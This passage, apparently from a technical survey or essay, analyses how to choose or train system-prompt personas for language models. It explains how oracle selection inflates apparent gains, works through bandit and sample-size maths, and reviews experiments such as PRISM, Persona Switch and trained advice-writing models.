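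Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, studies the same quantities for routing, or choosing a model instead of a prompt for each question. In one example with two questions and two models, each model always answers a different question correctly and always fails the other. Using the same model for both questions scores 1/2, while choosing the best model for each scores 1. Chen also proves that no method that commits to one option before seeing the answer can beat V. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected score on each question is then a weighted average of the options' accuracies, which can't exceed the highest one.

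For the bookkeeping app, suppose that 80% of questions come from landlords and 20% from shopkeepers, with these invented accuracies:

| Prompt | Landlords | Shopkeepers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lawyer | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Bookkeeper | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Better persona for each | 80% | 70% | 78% |

Picking the better persona for every question scores 4 points more than always using the tax lawyer. A selector that picks the better persona with probability c scores 58 + 20c per cent, so it beats the tax lawyer only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. A selector that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 73 per cent, one point less than the tax lawyer.

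The gain also depends on the mix of questions. If landlords and shopkeepers each sent half of the questions, both fixed prompts would score 65%, and perfect choice would gain 10 points. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The Capability Frontier*, where the gain from simulated routing between models grew almost steadily as the topics became more varied.

### How oracle selection inflates the gain

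Researchers cannot observe a(s, x) directly. They often run each prompt once on each question, and oracle selection then counts the question as solved if any prompt gave a right answer. If the answers are independent, the chance of this is

U(x) = 1 − ∏ₛ (1 − a(s, x))

where the product runs over all the prompts. U(x) is at least as high as the best single a(s, x) and usually higher, because the model gets one attempt per prompt. A real selector gets one attempt in total.

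Take ten personas that make no difference at all. Under each of them, the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always fails 20%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Every persona scores

0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.70

Oracle selection misses a coin-flip question only if all ten answers are wrong, which happens about once in a thousand times. It therefore scores

0.60 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.80

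Because a(s, x) is the same for all ten personas, F and V are both 0.70, and no selector can beat 70% in expectation. The extra ten points are therefore not a benefit of matching personas to questions, though they look like one.

The 80% figure depends on the answers being independent. Chen shows that the accuracies alone determine only a range for the oracle's score. If all ten personas always succeeded or failed together on the coin-flip questions, the oracle would score 70%. If two of them always had opposite results on those questions, the oracle would score 80% with just those two.

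Running each persona more often reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Suppose a researcher runs all ten personas ten times on each question and reports the best persona's success rate. On a coin-flip question, the best of the ten will get about 7.4 of its ten answers right by luck, so the oracle still appears to score about 74%. Statisticians call the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high the optimizer's curse. Fowler and colleagues found that the excess grows with the number of options and, in the simplest case, shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In their data from 21 models, with ten answers per question, the curse inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

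After this correction, choosing the best model for each question still raised average accuracy from 82.4%, the mean score of each benchmark's top model, to 88.8%. Models from different companies probably differ more in which questions they can answer than one model does under different personas, so the gain from choosing personas may be much smaller.

The problem is older than language models. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown studied programs that solve logic puzzles, including some that make random choices as they search. They pointed out that an oracle choosing among many copies of one of these randomized programs would appear to beat the program itself, because it could pick the luckiest run on each puzzle. On one set of random puzzles, this effect accounted for about 15% of the apparent gap between the best single program and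 the oracle.

Inflation could also explain part of a puzzling result for personas. Zheng and colleagues found that taking the best role for each question raised accuracy significantly, but that roles picked by a predictor often did no better than random ones. This would happen if the roles made no difference, as in the worked example, or if they made a real difference that the predictors could not learn.

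### Two checks on an oracle's score

One check is to choose personas using one set of answers and score them on another. In the worked example, a researcher would record one answer per persona, pick for each question a persona that got it right, and ask that persona the question again. The new answer to a coin-flip question is right half the time, so the score falls back to 70%.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, applied this check to models that control simulated robots. They restored the same moment in a task, tried 16 actions the model had proposed, and let the model finish the task several times after each one. Choosing the action with the best results appeared to raise the success rate by 10.2 points over the average action. When they chose the action using three runs and scored it on a fourth, the gain was 0.9 points, or 9% of the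 apparent gain. The 16 actions were nearly identical. When the researchers tested deliberately different actions, 67% to 95% of the apparent gain remained.

The check can also understate a real gain, because one answer per prompt is weak evidence of which prompt is better. On the landlords' questions, the tax lawyer is right 80% of the time and the bookkeeper 60%. Oracle selection between them would score 92%. Choosing on one answer each and scoring on a new one would give 72%, because the two personas often tie and the bookkeeper sometimes does better by luck. The true value of the best choice is 80%, and both figures move closer to it with more answers per prompt.

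In some cases most of the apparent gain is real. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied how many answers a model should generate for each science problem before taking a majority vote. Choosing the best number for each problem appeared to gain 14 points for one model and 17 for another, and the paper estimates that 4 to 5 of those points were inflation. However, the selection rules it tested achieved none of the remaining gain.

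This check does not work if the researcher always takes the most probable next token. Each persona then gives the same answer every time, so a(s, x) is either 0 or 1 and repeated runs add no information. The ten personas might still differ on the coin-flip questions, but only because small changes in wording happened to change the answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that removing randomness in this way can turn variation between runs into variation between questions. A better test in this case is to train the selector on some questions and score it on others.

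The other check is to give the model as many tries without a persona as the oracle has personas. If the model has accuracy q(x) on question x without a persona, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries, averaged over the questions, is

average over x of [1 − (1 − q(x))ᵏ]

which is the measure that *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses for repeated sampling. If the empty prompt is as accurate as the personas in the worked example, ten tries also score about 80%. The oracle's advantage then comes from the number of tries and not from the personas.

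Chen made this comparison with three models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), using 30 answers per model to each of 500 competition maths problems. Asking each of the three models once produced at least one right answer on 97.99% of problems, as did asking the smallest model three times. An oracle based on one answer per model could have scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 runs it used.

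Equal scores show only that the oracle's score is not evidence of a gain from choosing. Choosing may still help. In Chen's data, picking the best model for each problem scored an estimated 1.3 points higher than always using the smallest model, though that estimate is somewhat inflated because the same answers were used both to choose the model and to score it.

### A model that prompts itself

Without a list to choose from, a model can write a system prompt for itself and then answer under it. If w is an instruction such as "write a system prompt for this question", the earlier formula for a prompt-writing model applies, with the same weights θ in both factors:

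p_self(y | x) = Σₛ p_θ(s | w, x) · p_θ(y | s, x)

Step-by-step reasoning has the same form, with the written reasoning in place of s.

The prompt s adds no information about the right answer beyond what the question and the weights already contain. It can still help, because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that has to answer immediately has little chance to work out that the landlord's question involves two countries. Writing a prompt first gives the model more computation, and its answer then depends on the result. If the prompt reads "establish both countries first", the model is more likely to do so.

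The accuracy of self-prompting on question x is the average of a(s, x) over the prompts the model might write. This can be lower than the model's accuracy with no prompt. Suppose the model scores 72% on landlords' questions without a prompt. When it writes its own, 70% of the time the prompt is good and it scores 80%. The other 30% of the time it misreads the question and scores 50%. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, one point lower than without a prompt. A mistaken prompt may also be harder to recover from than a mistaken line of reasoning, because models learn to give the system prompt priority. Models that already reason at length before answering may gain little, since they can make the same notes in their reasoning.

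Related evidence suggests that models are not naturally good at this kind of choice. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) had four models choose among six ways of approaching a task, including answering directly. The models' own choices had mixed results, while small classifiers trained on earlier outcomes consistently beat the best fixed approach. The models did not have those outcomes when they chose. A separate prompt-writing model can similarly add information if it knows something the answering model does not.

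Context distillation can also make the prompt unnecessary. *P^2O* (2026) applies it to questions that are hard for a model. It leaves out tokens whose probability differs too much with and without the prompt, because these may depend on the prompt.

### Training a model to choose

Let q_φ(s | x) be the probability that a selector or prompt-writing model with weights φ produces prompt s for question x. Training aims to maximise the average accuracy of the answers:

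J(φ) = average over x of Σₛ q_φ(s | x) · a(s, x)

If the model always produced the best prompt for each question, J would equal V. Since a(s, x) is unknown, training works from samples. It draws a prompt, runs the answering model, and sets the reward R to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the weights, called the policy gradient, is

∇J(φ) = E[(R − b(x)) · ∇log q_φ(s | x)]

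where E is the average over questions, prompts and answers, and b(x) is a baseline such as the average reward that several prompts earned on the same question. A prompt becomes more likely if it earned more than the baseline and less likely if it earned less. The formula does not involve the answering model's weights, so a developer can train a prompt-writing model for a commercial model that is available only as a paid service. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original prompt-writing model.

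In the worked example, there is nothing to learn from this training. Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong earn the same reward under every prompt, so R − b(x) is zero. On coin-flip questions the reward varies only by luck, so the changes to the model cancel out on average. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) had the same problem in *RLPE*, when they trained a model to write one prompt per task. They removed questions whose results did not depend on the prompt, which cut the training data by up to half for some benchmarks.

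When a model writes its own prompt, the same weights produce both the prompt and the answer, so the gradient gains a second term, ∇log p_θ(y | s, x), for the answer. Training may then improve the model's answers without improving its prompts. To find out whether better prompts contributed, researchers would have to compare the model with a copy given the same training without the prompt-writing step.

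If the prompts come from a fixed list, choosing among them is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one option and sees the reward for that option only. A bandit that ignores the question learns a single set of probabilities q(s) for all questions. At most it can match the best fixed prompt, so it can never score above F. A contextual bandit reads the question first and learns q(s | x), which allows it to approach V. In the bookkeeping app, the bandit that ignores the question could reach 74% and the contextual bandit 78%. The contextual bandit has more to learn, though, because it has to find out which features of a question matter and will rarely see the same question twice.

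Learning from old usage logs is also difficult because a prompt that developers used mostly on easy questions looks better than it is, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*. Suppose two prompts each score 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. If 80% of the first prompt's questions were easy but only 20% of the second's were, the logs would show 82% for the first and 58% for the second. Their method estimates how much of each result is due to the question and removes that part before comparing prompts. A bandit that picks prompts at random in its early trials avoids much of this bias.

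### How many trials a comparison takes

Even an unbiased comparison needs a lot of data when the prompts are close. To distinguish accuracies p₁ and p₂ with separate sets of questions, the number of trials required for each prompt is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For accuracies of 80% and 82%,

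n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,000

Testing ten personas against no persona creates ten chances for a persona to look better by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false positive by ten, which raises the number of trials needed to about 10,000 per prompt.

Comparing prompts on the same questions reduces the number, because both prompts tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, subtracts this shared variation. If the correlation between the two prompts' results is ρ, the term in square brackets becomes

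p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

With ρ = 0.5, about 3,000 questions are enough if each is answered under both prompts. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Two prompts for the same model may agree more often than two models do, which would reduce the number further.

Averaging several answers per question also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures separately the noise from the choice of questions and the noise in a model's answers, and finds that the noise in the answers is usually larger when two models are tested on the same questions. HumanEval, for example, is a programming test with 164 questions. Without averaging or pairing (comparing the models question by question), two models near 50% accuracy on it must differ by about 11 points for the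 difference to be significant. With both, 2 to 4 points are enough.

A developer who only wants a good prompt can stop searching earlier. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) counted a search as successful if it found a prompt with at least 95% of the best one's performance. Adding trials helped a great deal at first and much less later.

A selector has to learn such differences separately for each kind of question, but large differences take few trials to detect. The tax lawyer's 20-point lead on landlords' questions would show up in about 80 trials per persona, even without pairing. A selector could quickly learn to avoid a persona that does great harm on one kind of question, like the poet that left GPT-4o mini guessing at algebra. Most expert personas change accuracy by only one or two points, so learning where one helps would take thousands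 of trials for each kind of question.

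## Experiments in picking a persona from a list

The experiments so far confirm that small differences between personas are hard to learn. Classifiers that tried to pick the best of many roles for each question did little better than chance. The two methods with the clearest gains make the simpler choice of whether to use a persona at all, and it is unclear how much of either gain comes from the persona.

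### Predicting the best of 162 roles

After finding that none of their 162 roles beat an empty prompt on average, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a program could find the right role for each question. They used the largest model they had from each of four families: FLAN-T5-XXL, Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They kept 70% of their 2,410 questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and compared seven ways of choosing:

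- a random role for each question;
- the single role that did best on the training questions, which amounts to a fixed system prompt;
- the role from the question's own field that did best in training;
- the role prompt closest in meaning to the question;
- a domain classifier, a small language model that predicts the question's field and then uses the best role from that field;
- a role classifier, which predicts directly which of the 162 roles will succeed;
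- oracle selection.

The paper plots each method's accuracy without printing the percentages, but the order is clear. Oracle selection did far better than the rest, as it would even if roles made no difference. Most of the usable methods were only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they were worse.

The domain classifier named the right field for 78.1% of the test questions, whereas always guessing the most common field would have been right for 6.9%. It failed because, across all the models, roles from the question's field were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than other roles. A role's similarity to the questions also predicted its accuracy poorly. The correlation between the two was 0.39 at best, and for Qwen2.5-72B it was −0.02.

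The role classifier's results look contradictory at first. Its F1 score was 0.34 for FLAN-T5, 0.39 for Mistral, 0.71 for Llama and 0.77 for Qwen, so it seemed to predict best for the model on which selection worked worst. A high F1 score does not require any ability to tell roles apart, however. Suppose that personas make no difference and a model answers 80% of questions correctly under all 162 of them. A classifier that names every role for every question finds all the successful roles and is right 80% of the time, so its F1 score is

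2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

Its output would still be useless for choosing a role. Qwen2.5-72B comes close to this case, since none of the 162 roles significantly changed its accuracy.

The test set held only about 480 questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large gain from these selectors, but it could easily have missed a gain of one point.

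### Whether the best persona stays the best

Every trained selector depends on a persona's past performance predicting its future performance. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested how far that holds when a researcher changes details that should not matter. They gave five models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, social common sense and cultural norms. The 41 personas included occupations such as lawyer and biologist, social and political identities, and an empty prompt.

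Each persona answered every question in 48 settings, combining four wordings of the persona, four wordings of the task and three temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The persona wordings ranged from the bare name ("a lawyer") to an instruction to adopt that identity and stay strictly in line with its nature. The task wordings asked either for the answer alone or for an explanation as well, with or without a reminder to consider the persona.

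The researchers defined three measures of instability, each averaged over the personas. The first is the typical change in accuracy between two settings:

accuracy instability = average of |accuracy in setting i − accuracy in setting j| over all pairs of settings

Outcome instability measures how much a persona's rank among the 41 moves from setting to setting. It gives more weight to settings in which the personas' accuracies differ widely, and it is scaled by the average size of those differences, so that reshuffling among near-equal personas counts for less. Question instability looks at which questions a persona gets right:

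question instability = 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one setting)

If a persona gets questions A, B and C right in one setting and B, C and D right in another, its accuracy is the same in both, but its question instability is 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Question instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
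| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8 |

The last column matters most for per-question selection. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy usually changed by less than two points between settings, yet with a typical persona it failed at least once on more than half of the questions it could answer. The measure is strict, because one wrong answer in 48 settings is enough to make a question count as unstable. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time would get it right in all 48 settings with a probability of only 0.98⁴⁸, or 38%. With a subset of 12 settings, the model's question instability was 32.1%. Even so, a record of which persona answered which question correctly is clearly noisy training data for a selector.

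When Guerra-Solano and Li varied one detail at a time, the wording of the task generally caused more instability than the wording of the persona or the temperature. They also compared a stable setting (the bare persona name, a request for the answer alone and no randomness) with an unstable one (the long persona wording, a request for an explanation in keeping with the persona and the highest temperature). The best and worst personas differed between the two settings, but all three details changed together, so the comparison does not show that the task wording alone caused the difference.

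Luck could also have changed which persona came first. If 41 personas were equally good, the same one would come first in two independent settings only once in 41 times. Either way, a selector trained under one template may have learned a preference that disappears when someone rewrites the instructions. Developers therefore need to test it on wordings that it did not train on, and they probably need new training data whenever the template changes.

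For the smallest Qwen model, some of the instability comes from marking. The marking program could not read 13.2% of the model's replies when the prompt gave only the persona's name, and 25.5% when the prompt told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. Total errors, which include unreadable replies, rose from 53.5% to 59.5%. Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that unreadable replies do not explain the differences in accuracy, but for this model unreadable replies rose about twice as much as total errors, so they could account for the whole increase in errors. For the three largest models, at most 1.5% of replies were unreadable.

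The researchers also repeated Zheng and colleagues' attempt to predict the best persona. They trained 48 role classifiers for each model, one per setting, and found that the best persona was no easier to predict in stable settings than in unstable ones. F1 scores were higher when the task asked for an explanation, except with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers suggest that explaining keeps a model closer to its persona, which makes the persona's effect more regular.

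The changes in F1 may simply reflect changes in accuracy, since F1 can rise when a model gets more questions right under every persona. When they explained their answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were more accurate and Qwen2.5-1.5B was less accurate, and F1 moved in the same direction for all three. Llama-3.2-1B was the exception, as its F1 rose although its accuracy fell slightly. A more direct test would let each classifier choose personas for new questions and compare the resulting accuracy with that of the best fixed persona.

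### Learning a preference from rewards

A bandit can learn as it goes, without the table of past results that a classifier needs. Students in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, tried this approach in what they call a toy experiment. *[CS2881r] Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning* reports three versions. In each, a program kept a probability for every persona on a short list, drew a persona, had a language model answer a question under it, and used the reward to adjust the probabilities.

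The first version used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model solved them whether it answered as Alan Turing, Marie Curie or Beyoncé, so the program couldn't choose between personas by correctness. The reward also took style into account, and Turing often won because his answers had more precise, mathematical phrasing. The Beyoncé persona, by contrast, compared breaking down a problem to breaking down a beat in the studio.

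For the second version, the students wrote specialist questions on music theory, tennis and physics so that the choice of persona would matter. They told GPT-4o to use only what its persona would know. They expected, for example, that only Mozart could name the chord on the raised seventh degree of a melodic minor scale. But GPT-4o did not limit its knowledge this way, and as Albert Einstein it answered most questions in every field.

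On the music questions, the program learned to choose Mozart least often. The Mozart answers contained too much history and personal reminiscence, in an old-fashioned, whimsical style, and the reward model gave them low scores. Einstein, whose answers were straightforward, came first, and the film director Christopher Nolan came second. Matching the persona to the subject, as a domain classifier or a similarity search does, would have picked the persona with the lowest reward. The result reflects the persona's style more than its knowledge, because a plain "expert in music theory" might have done well.

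The third version used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model answers. The students turned both into true-or-false questions so that the reward for each answer was 1 or 0. They tried a list of famous people and a list of character descriptions, with models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The reward did not seem to rise during training, and the leading personas ended close together. On UltraFeedback, the top-ranked famous people were Jesus Christ, Thomas Edison and Genghis Khan, in order of model size, which looks more like chance than a useful preference.

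The students blame noise. Each turn used a new random question, and the difference between easy and hard questions was large enough to hide the difference between personas. A baseline taken from several personas on the same question would remove much of this noise.

Better training would not have made the program choose a prompt for each question, though. As described, it was a bandit that ignored the question and kept one set of probabilities per dataset, so at best it could match the best fixed prompt. The most encouraging result also came from fixed prompts. The best character descriptions significantly raised the score on held-out TruthfulQA questions. These included a "first-principles thinker" and someone obsessed with clarity and simplicity, which are closer to instructions about method than to identities.

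### Choosing after the model has answered

All of these selectors commit to a persona before the model answers. In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (2024), Kim, Yang and Jung instead had the model answer each question once with a persona and once without, then had a model choose between the two answers. This takes at least twice as much computation, but a chooser that has both answers can do better than the best persona for each question, because it can also select answers that are right by luck.

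For the same reason, the method needs to be compared with choosing between two answers from the better persona. In the bookkeeping app, a perfect chooser between the tax lawyer's and the bookkeeper's answers to landlords would score 92%, the same as oracle selection. But the tax lawyer is right 80% of the time, so two independent answers from the tax lawyer would include a right one 96% of the time. A chooser might therefore gain more from two answers under the better persona than from one answer under each.

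The same three researchers later moved the choice inside the answer. In the method that Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Persona Switch*, describe, the model writes the next step of its solution, up to a blank line, both with the persona and without it. The program keeps the step in which the model was more confident, and both versions continue from the text kept so far. Confidence is the average gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each position. For a step of n tokens,

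confidence = (1/n) · Σⱼ [P(likeliest token at j) − P(second likeliest token at j)]

If the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 at one position and 0.60 and 0.30 at the next, the gaps would be 0.85 and 0.30, and the confidence would be their average, 0.575. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's probabilities. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, with the personas that Kong and colleagues wrote for these tasks.

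| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 41.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 |
| Persona | 35.9 | 57.6 | 67.6 |
| Less confident step | 37.4 | 58.0 | 69.4 |
| Random step | 40.6 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| More confident step (Persona Switch) | 44.1 | 65.6 | 74.5 |

Choosing by confidence beat choosing at random by three to four points on every model, so confidence was a useful signal. But choosing at random between persona and no persona at each step also beat both ordinary prompts on the two Llama models. Some of the gain therefore comes from mixing or from writing in steps, rather than from knowing when the persona helps. Kim and colleagues did not test choosing between two steps written without a persona, so the persona's own contribution is unknown.

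Another of their experiments is closer to per-question selection. With Llama-3.2 3B on three of the benchmarks, they chose between complete answers by comparing the answers' confidence. Average accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 59.8% with no persona and 64.8% when choosing step by step. When applied to whole answers, this measure of confidence did not help in deciding when to use the persona.

### A gate trained on the model's own judgements

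The most elaborate selector is PRISM, which Hu and colleagues present in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. It reduces the choice to a gate that switches persona behaviour on or off, and it builds that behaviour into extra weights so that no persona prompt is necessary when a user asks a question. The training needs no outside questions or human ratings. It starts from the twelve personas whose effects the researchers had measured and has five stages:

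1. The model writes questions that should benefit from each persona's expertise.
2. It answers each question once with the matching persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers side by side, then again in the opposite order. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times. The question gets the label t = 1 if the persona wins and t = 0 otherwise.
4. The labelled questions train the gate.
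5. The answers that won with a persona train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the gate can switch on.

The strict rule in the third stage replaced an earlier method that scored answers one at a time. That method favoured long answers and sent too many questions to the personas. Under the strict rule, a model that always picks the first answer it reads produces a split verdict, which counts as a loss for the persona.

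The gate calculates

R(x) = σ(W · h(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers representing the last token of question x after the model's first layer, W is a set of learned weights, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The adapter switches on if R(x) is at least 0.5. For example, when W · h(x) is 0.8, R(x) is 0.69 and the adapter switches on, while −0.4 gives 0.40 and leaves it off. In practice, a small three-layer network replaces the single multiplication by W. The adapter alters only the layers after the first, so h(x) is the same whether the adapter is on or off.

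The adapter learns by context distillation from the answers that won with a persona prompt. On questions where the persona prompt lost, a second training term with half the weight keeps the adapter close to the original model. Because one adapter learns all twelve personas, the gate decides only whether to use persona behaviour, and the adapter must select which kind based on the question.

For Qwen2.5-7B, 282 of the 600 training questions had the label 1. The trained gate matched the labels 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for always leaving the adapter off. The labels may also be noisy. According to the paper's appendix, they mark questions on which at least one of the twelve personas beat the plain answer, which could happen by chance.

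### What the gate gained

Hu and colleagues combine fifteen scores into one overall figure out of 100: eight MT-Bench categories, four groups of MMLU subjects, and refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests. The table compares the original model, an expert prompt matched to each category, the adapter without a gate, and PRISM. The R1 models were trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

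| Model | Original | Matched expert | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

PRISM came first on every model. Its lead over matched experts on Llama is partly an artefact, because the expert figure includes the suspect score of 21.8% on social sciences. If Llama had kept its original score on those subjects, the matched experts would reach about 68.3.

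The gains over the original models are modest. About 60% of Qwen's gain came from MT-Bench, where its average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The rest came from refusing more harmful requests, and none came from MMLU. If the published margins are independent standard errors, the MT-Bench gain is about one standard error for Qwen, just under two for Mistral and more than three for Llama, whose average rose from 7.23 to 7.76. Llama's MT-Bench gain is hard to attribute to chance in the scoring, though well over a third of it came from the ten questions on extracting information.

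It is less clear that the personas produced the improvement. The adapter trains on answers that the model itself preferred in a comparison, which might help even if neither answer used a persona. Mistral's results suggest this. Matched expert prompts cut its MT-Bench average from 8.74 to 7.16, but the adapter distilled from selected persona answers raised it to 8.90 without a gate. Filtering the answers clearly made a large difference. Isolating the personas' contribution would require running the same pipeline with two plain answers to each question.

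With Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, 73% to 78% of harmful requests, and 10% to 100% of MT-Bench questions, depending on the category. Across the fifteen groups, it used the adapter more where matched experts had helped more, with a correlation of 0.65. PRISM kept Qwen's MMLU score of 71.7% because the gate left the adapter off for nearly all of those questions. Without the gate, the adapter lowered the score to 67.4%.

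The gate could produce these rates without identifying which individual questions need a persona. MMLU questions come with worked examples and lettered options, which make them look very different from an ordinary request, so a gate that uses the model's first layer could separate them by format alone. A developer who only wanted to protect multiple-choice accuracy could get much of the benefit from a simple rule based on format.

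With Llama, a safety monitor prompt raised refusals from 19.0% to 29.1% on JailbreakBench and from 66.5% to 79.0% on HarmBench, but PRISM's refusal rates were identical to the original model's on all three sets. Either the gate left the adapter off for these requests or the adapter had not learned to refuse them.

With the two R1 models, the gate sent 97.6% and 99.4% of all questions to the original model. If these shares cover every benchmark question, more than nine tenths of the questions come from MMLU, so the shares are weak evidence about open-ended requests. Matched expert prompts raised R1-Qwen's reasoning score from 5.75 to 6.70 and its coding score from 5.10 to 6.55, though any long prompt had tended to help this type of model. With PRISM, the scores were 5.80 and 5.15. The gate lost nearly all of that gain, but it also avoided the drop in MMLU accuracy, which the expert prompts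 had cut from 52.6% to 34.4%.

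## Experiments in training models to write prompts

Trained prompt-writing models have produced larger gains than persona selectors, often because the prompt-writing model learned information in training that the answering model lacked. The published prompts consist mostly of facts and instructions, with little use of personas.

### Expert identities from an untrained writer

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. They gave the model three hand-edited example descriptions to follow. For a request to describe an atom, the description began "You are a physicist specialized in atomic structure" and went on to mention protons, neutrons, the nucleus, the electron shells and the forces between particles, so it outlined the answer as well as defining a persona.

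GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with plain ones, and preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of cases and the plain one in 23%. The expert answers averaged 138 words, compared with 108 for the plain ones. A fixed prompt that told GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert in the field produced answers averaging 109 words, so the extra length came from the detailed descriptions rather than from just being told to act as an expert. Many model judges favour longer text, so it is hard to tell how much better the expert answers were.

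*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the technique on reasoning benchmarks and found an average accuracy gain of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This suggests that the answers GPT-4 preferred were no more likely to be correct, though it does not contradict those preferences, which measure something other than accuracy. *Principled Personas* later found similar gains from expert personas written for each question.

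### Advice for models that developers cannot retrain

GPT-3.5 received no feedback on whether its expert descriptions helped. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such feedback to train small open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, to write advice for commercial models whose weights they could not change. For each training question, the advice-writing model produces several pieces of advice, the commercial model answers with each one, and the answer's score is the reward for that advice. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average for that question. In the published templates, the advice goes in the user's message, next to the question, but it serves the same purpose as a system prompt.

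One of their tests resembles the bookkeeping app. The answering model receives a person's tax details and the complete filing instructions, and must calculate the tax due or the refund. After its first attempt, the writer comments and the answering model revises its answer. Another test is translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. It is scored with chrF, which measures how closely the translation matches a reference at the character level. The table compares the trained writer with an untrained one and with GEPA, an automatic search for a good fixed prompt.

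| Task | Answering model | No advice | Untrained writer | GEPA | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |

The untrained writer's comments made the tax answers worse, so a second attempt alone was not enough to produce the improvement. GEPA's result is a weak benchmark for fixed prompts on this task because giving no advice scored higher.

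The writers also helped stronger models that were not used in the training. The tax writer raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, but the test had only 25 cases, so the gain is between four and five more correct answers. The Kalamang writer raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, probably because GPT-5 already handled most of what had been difficult for GPT-4o mini.

A third writer learned to make coding agents quicker, with new advice every five steps. An agent that failed to fix the problem earned nothing, and one that succeeded earned

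reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

so a fix in 10 steps was worth 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps 0.625. With the trained writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 14.4 steps on average instead of 19.1 and still fixed 61.2% of the problems. The untrained writer saved slightly more steps, but the share of problems fixed fell to 52.6%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a reduction of 17%. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

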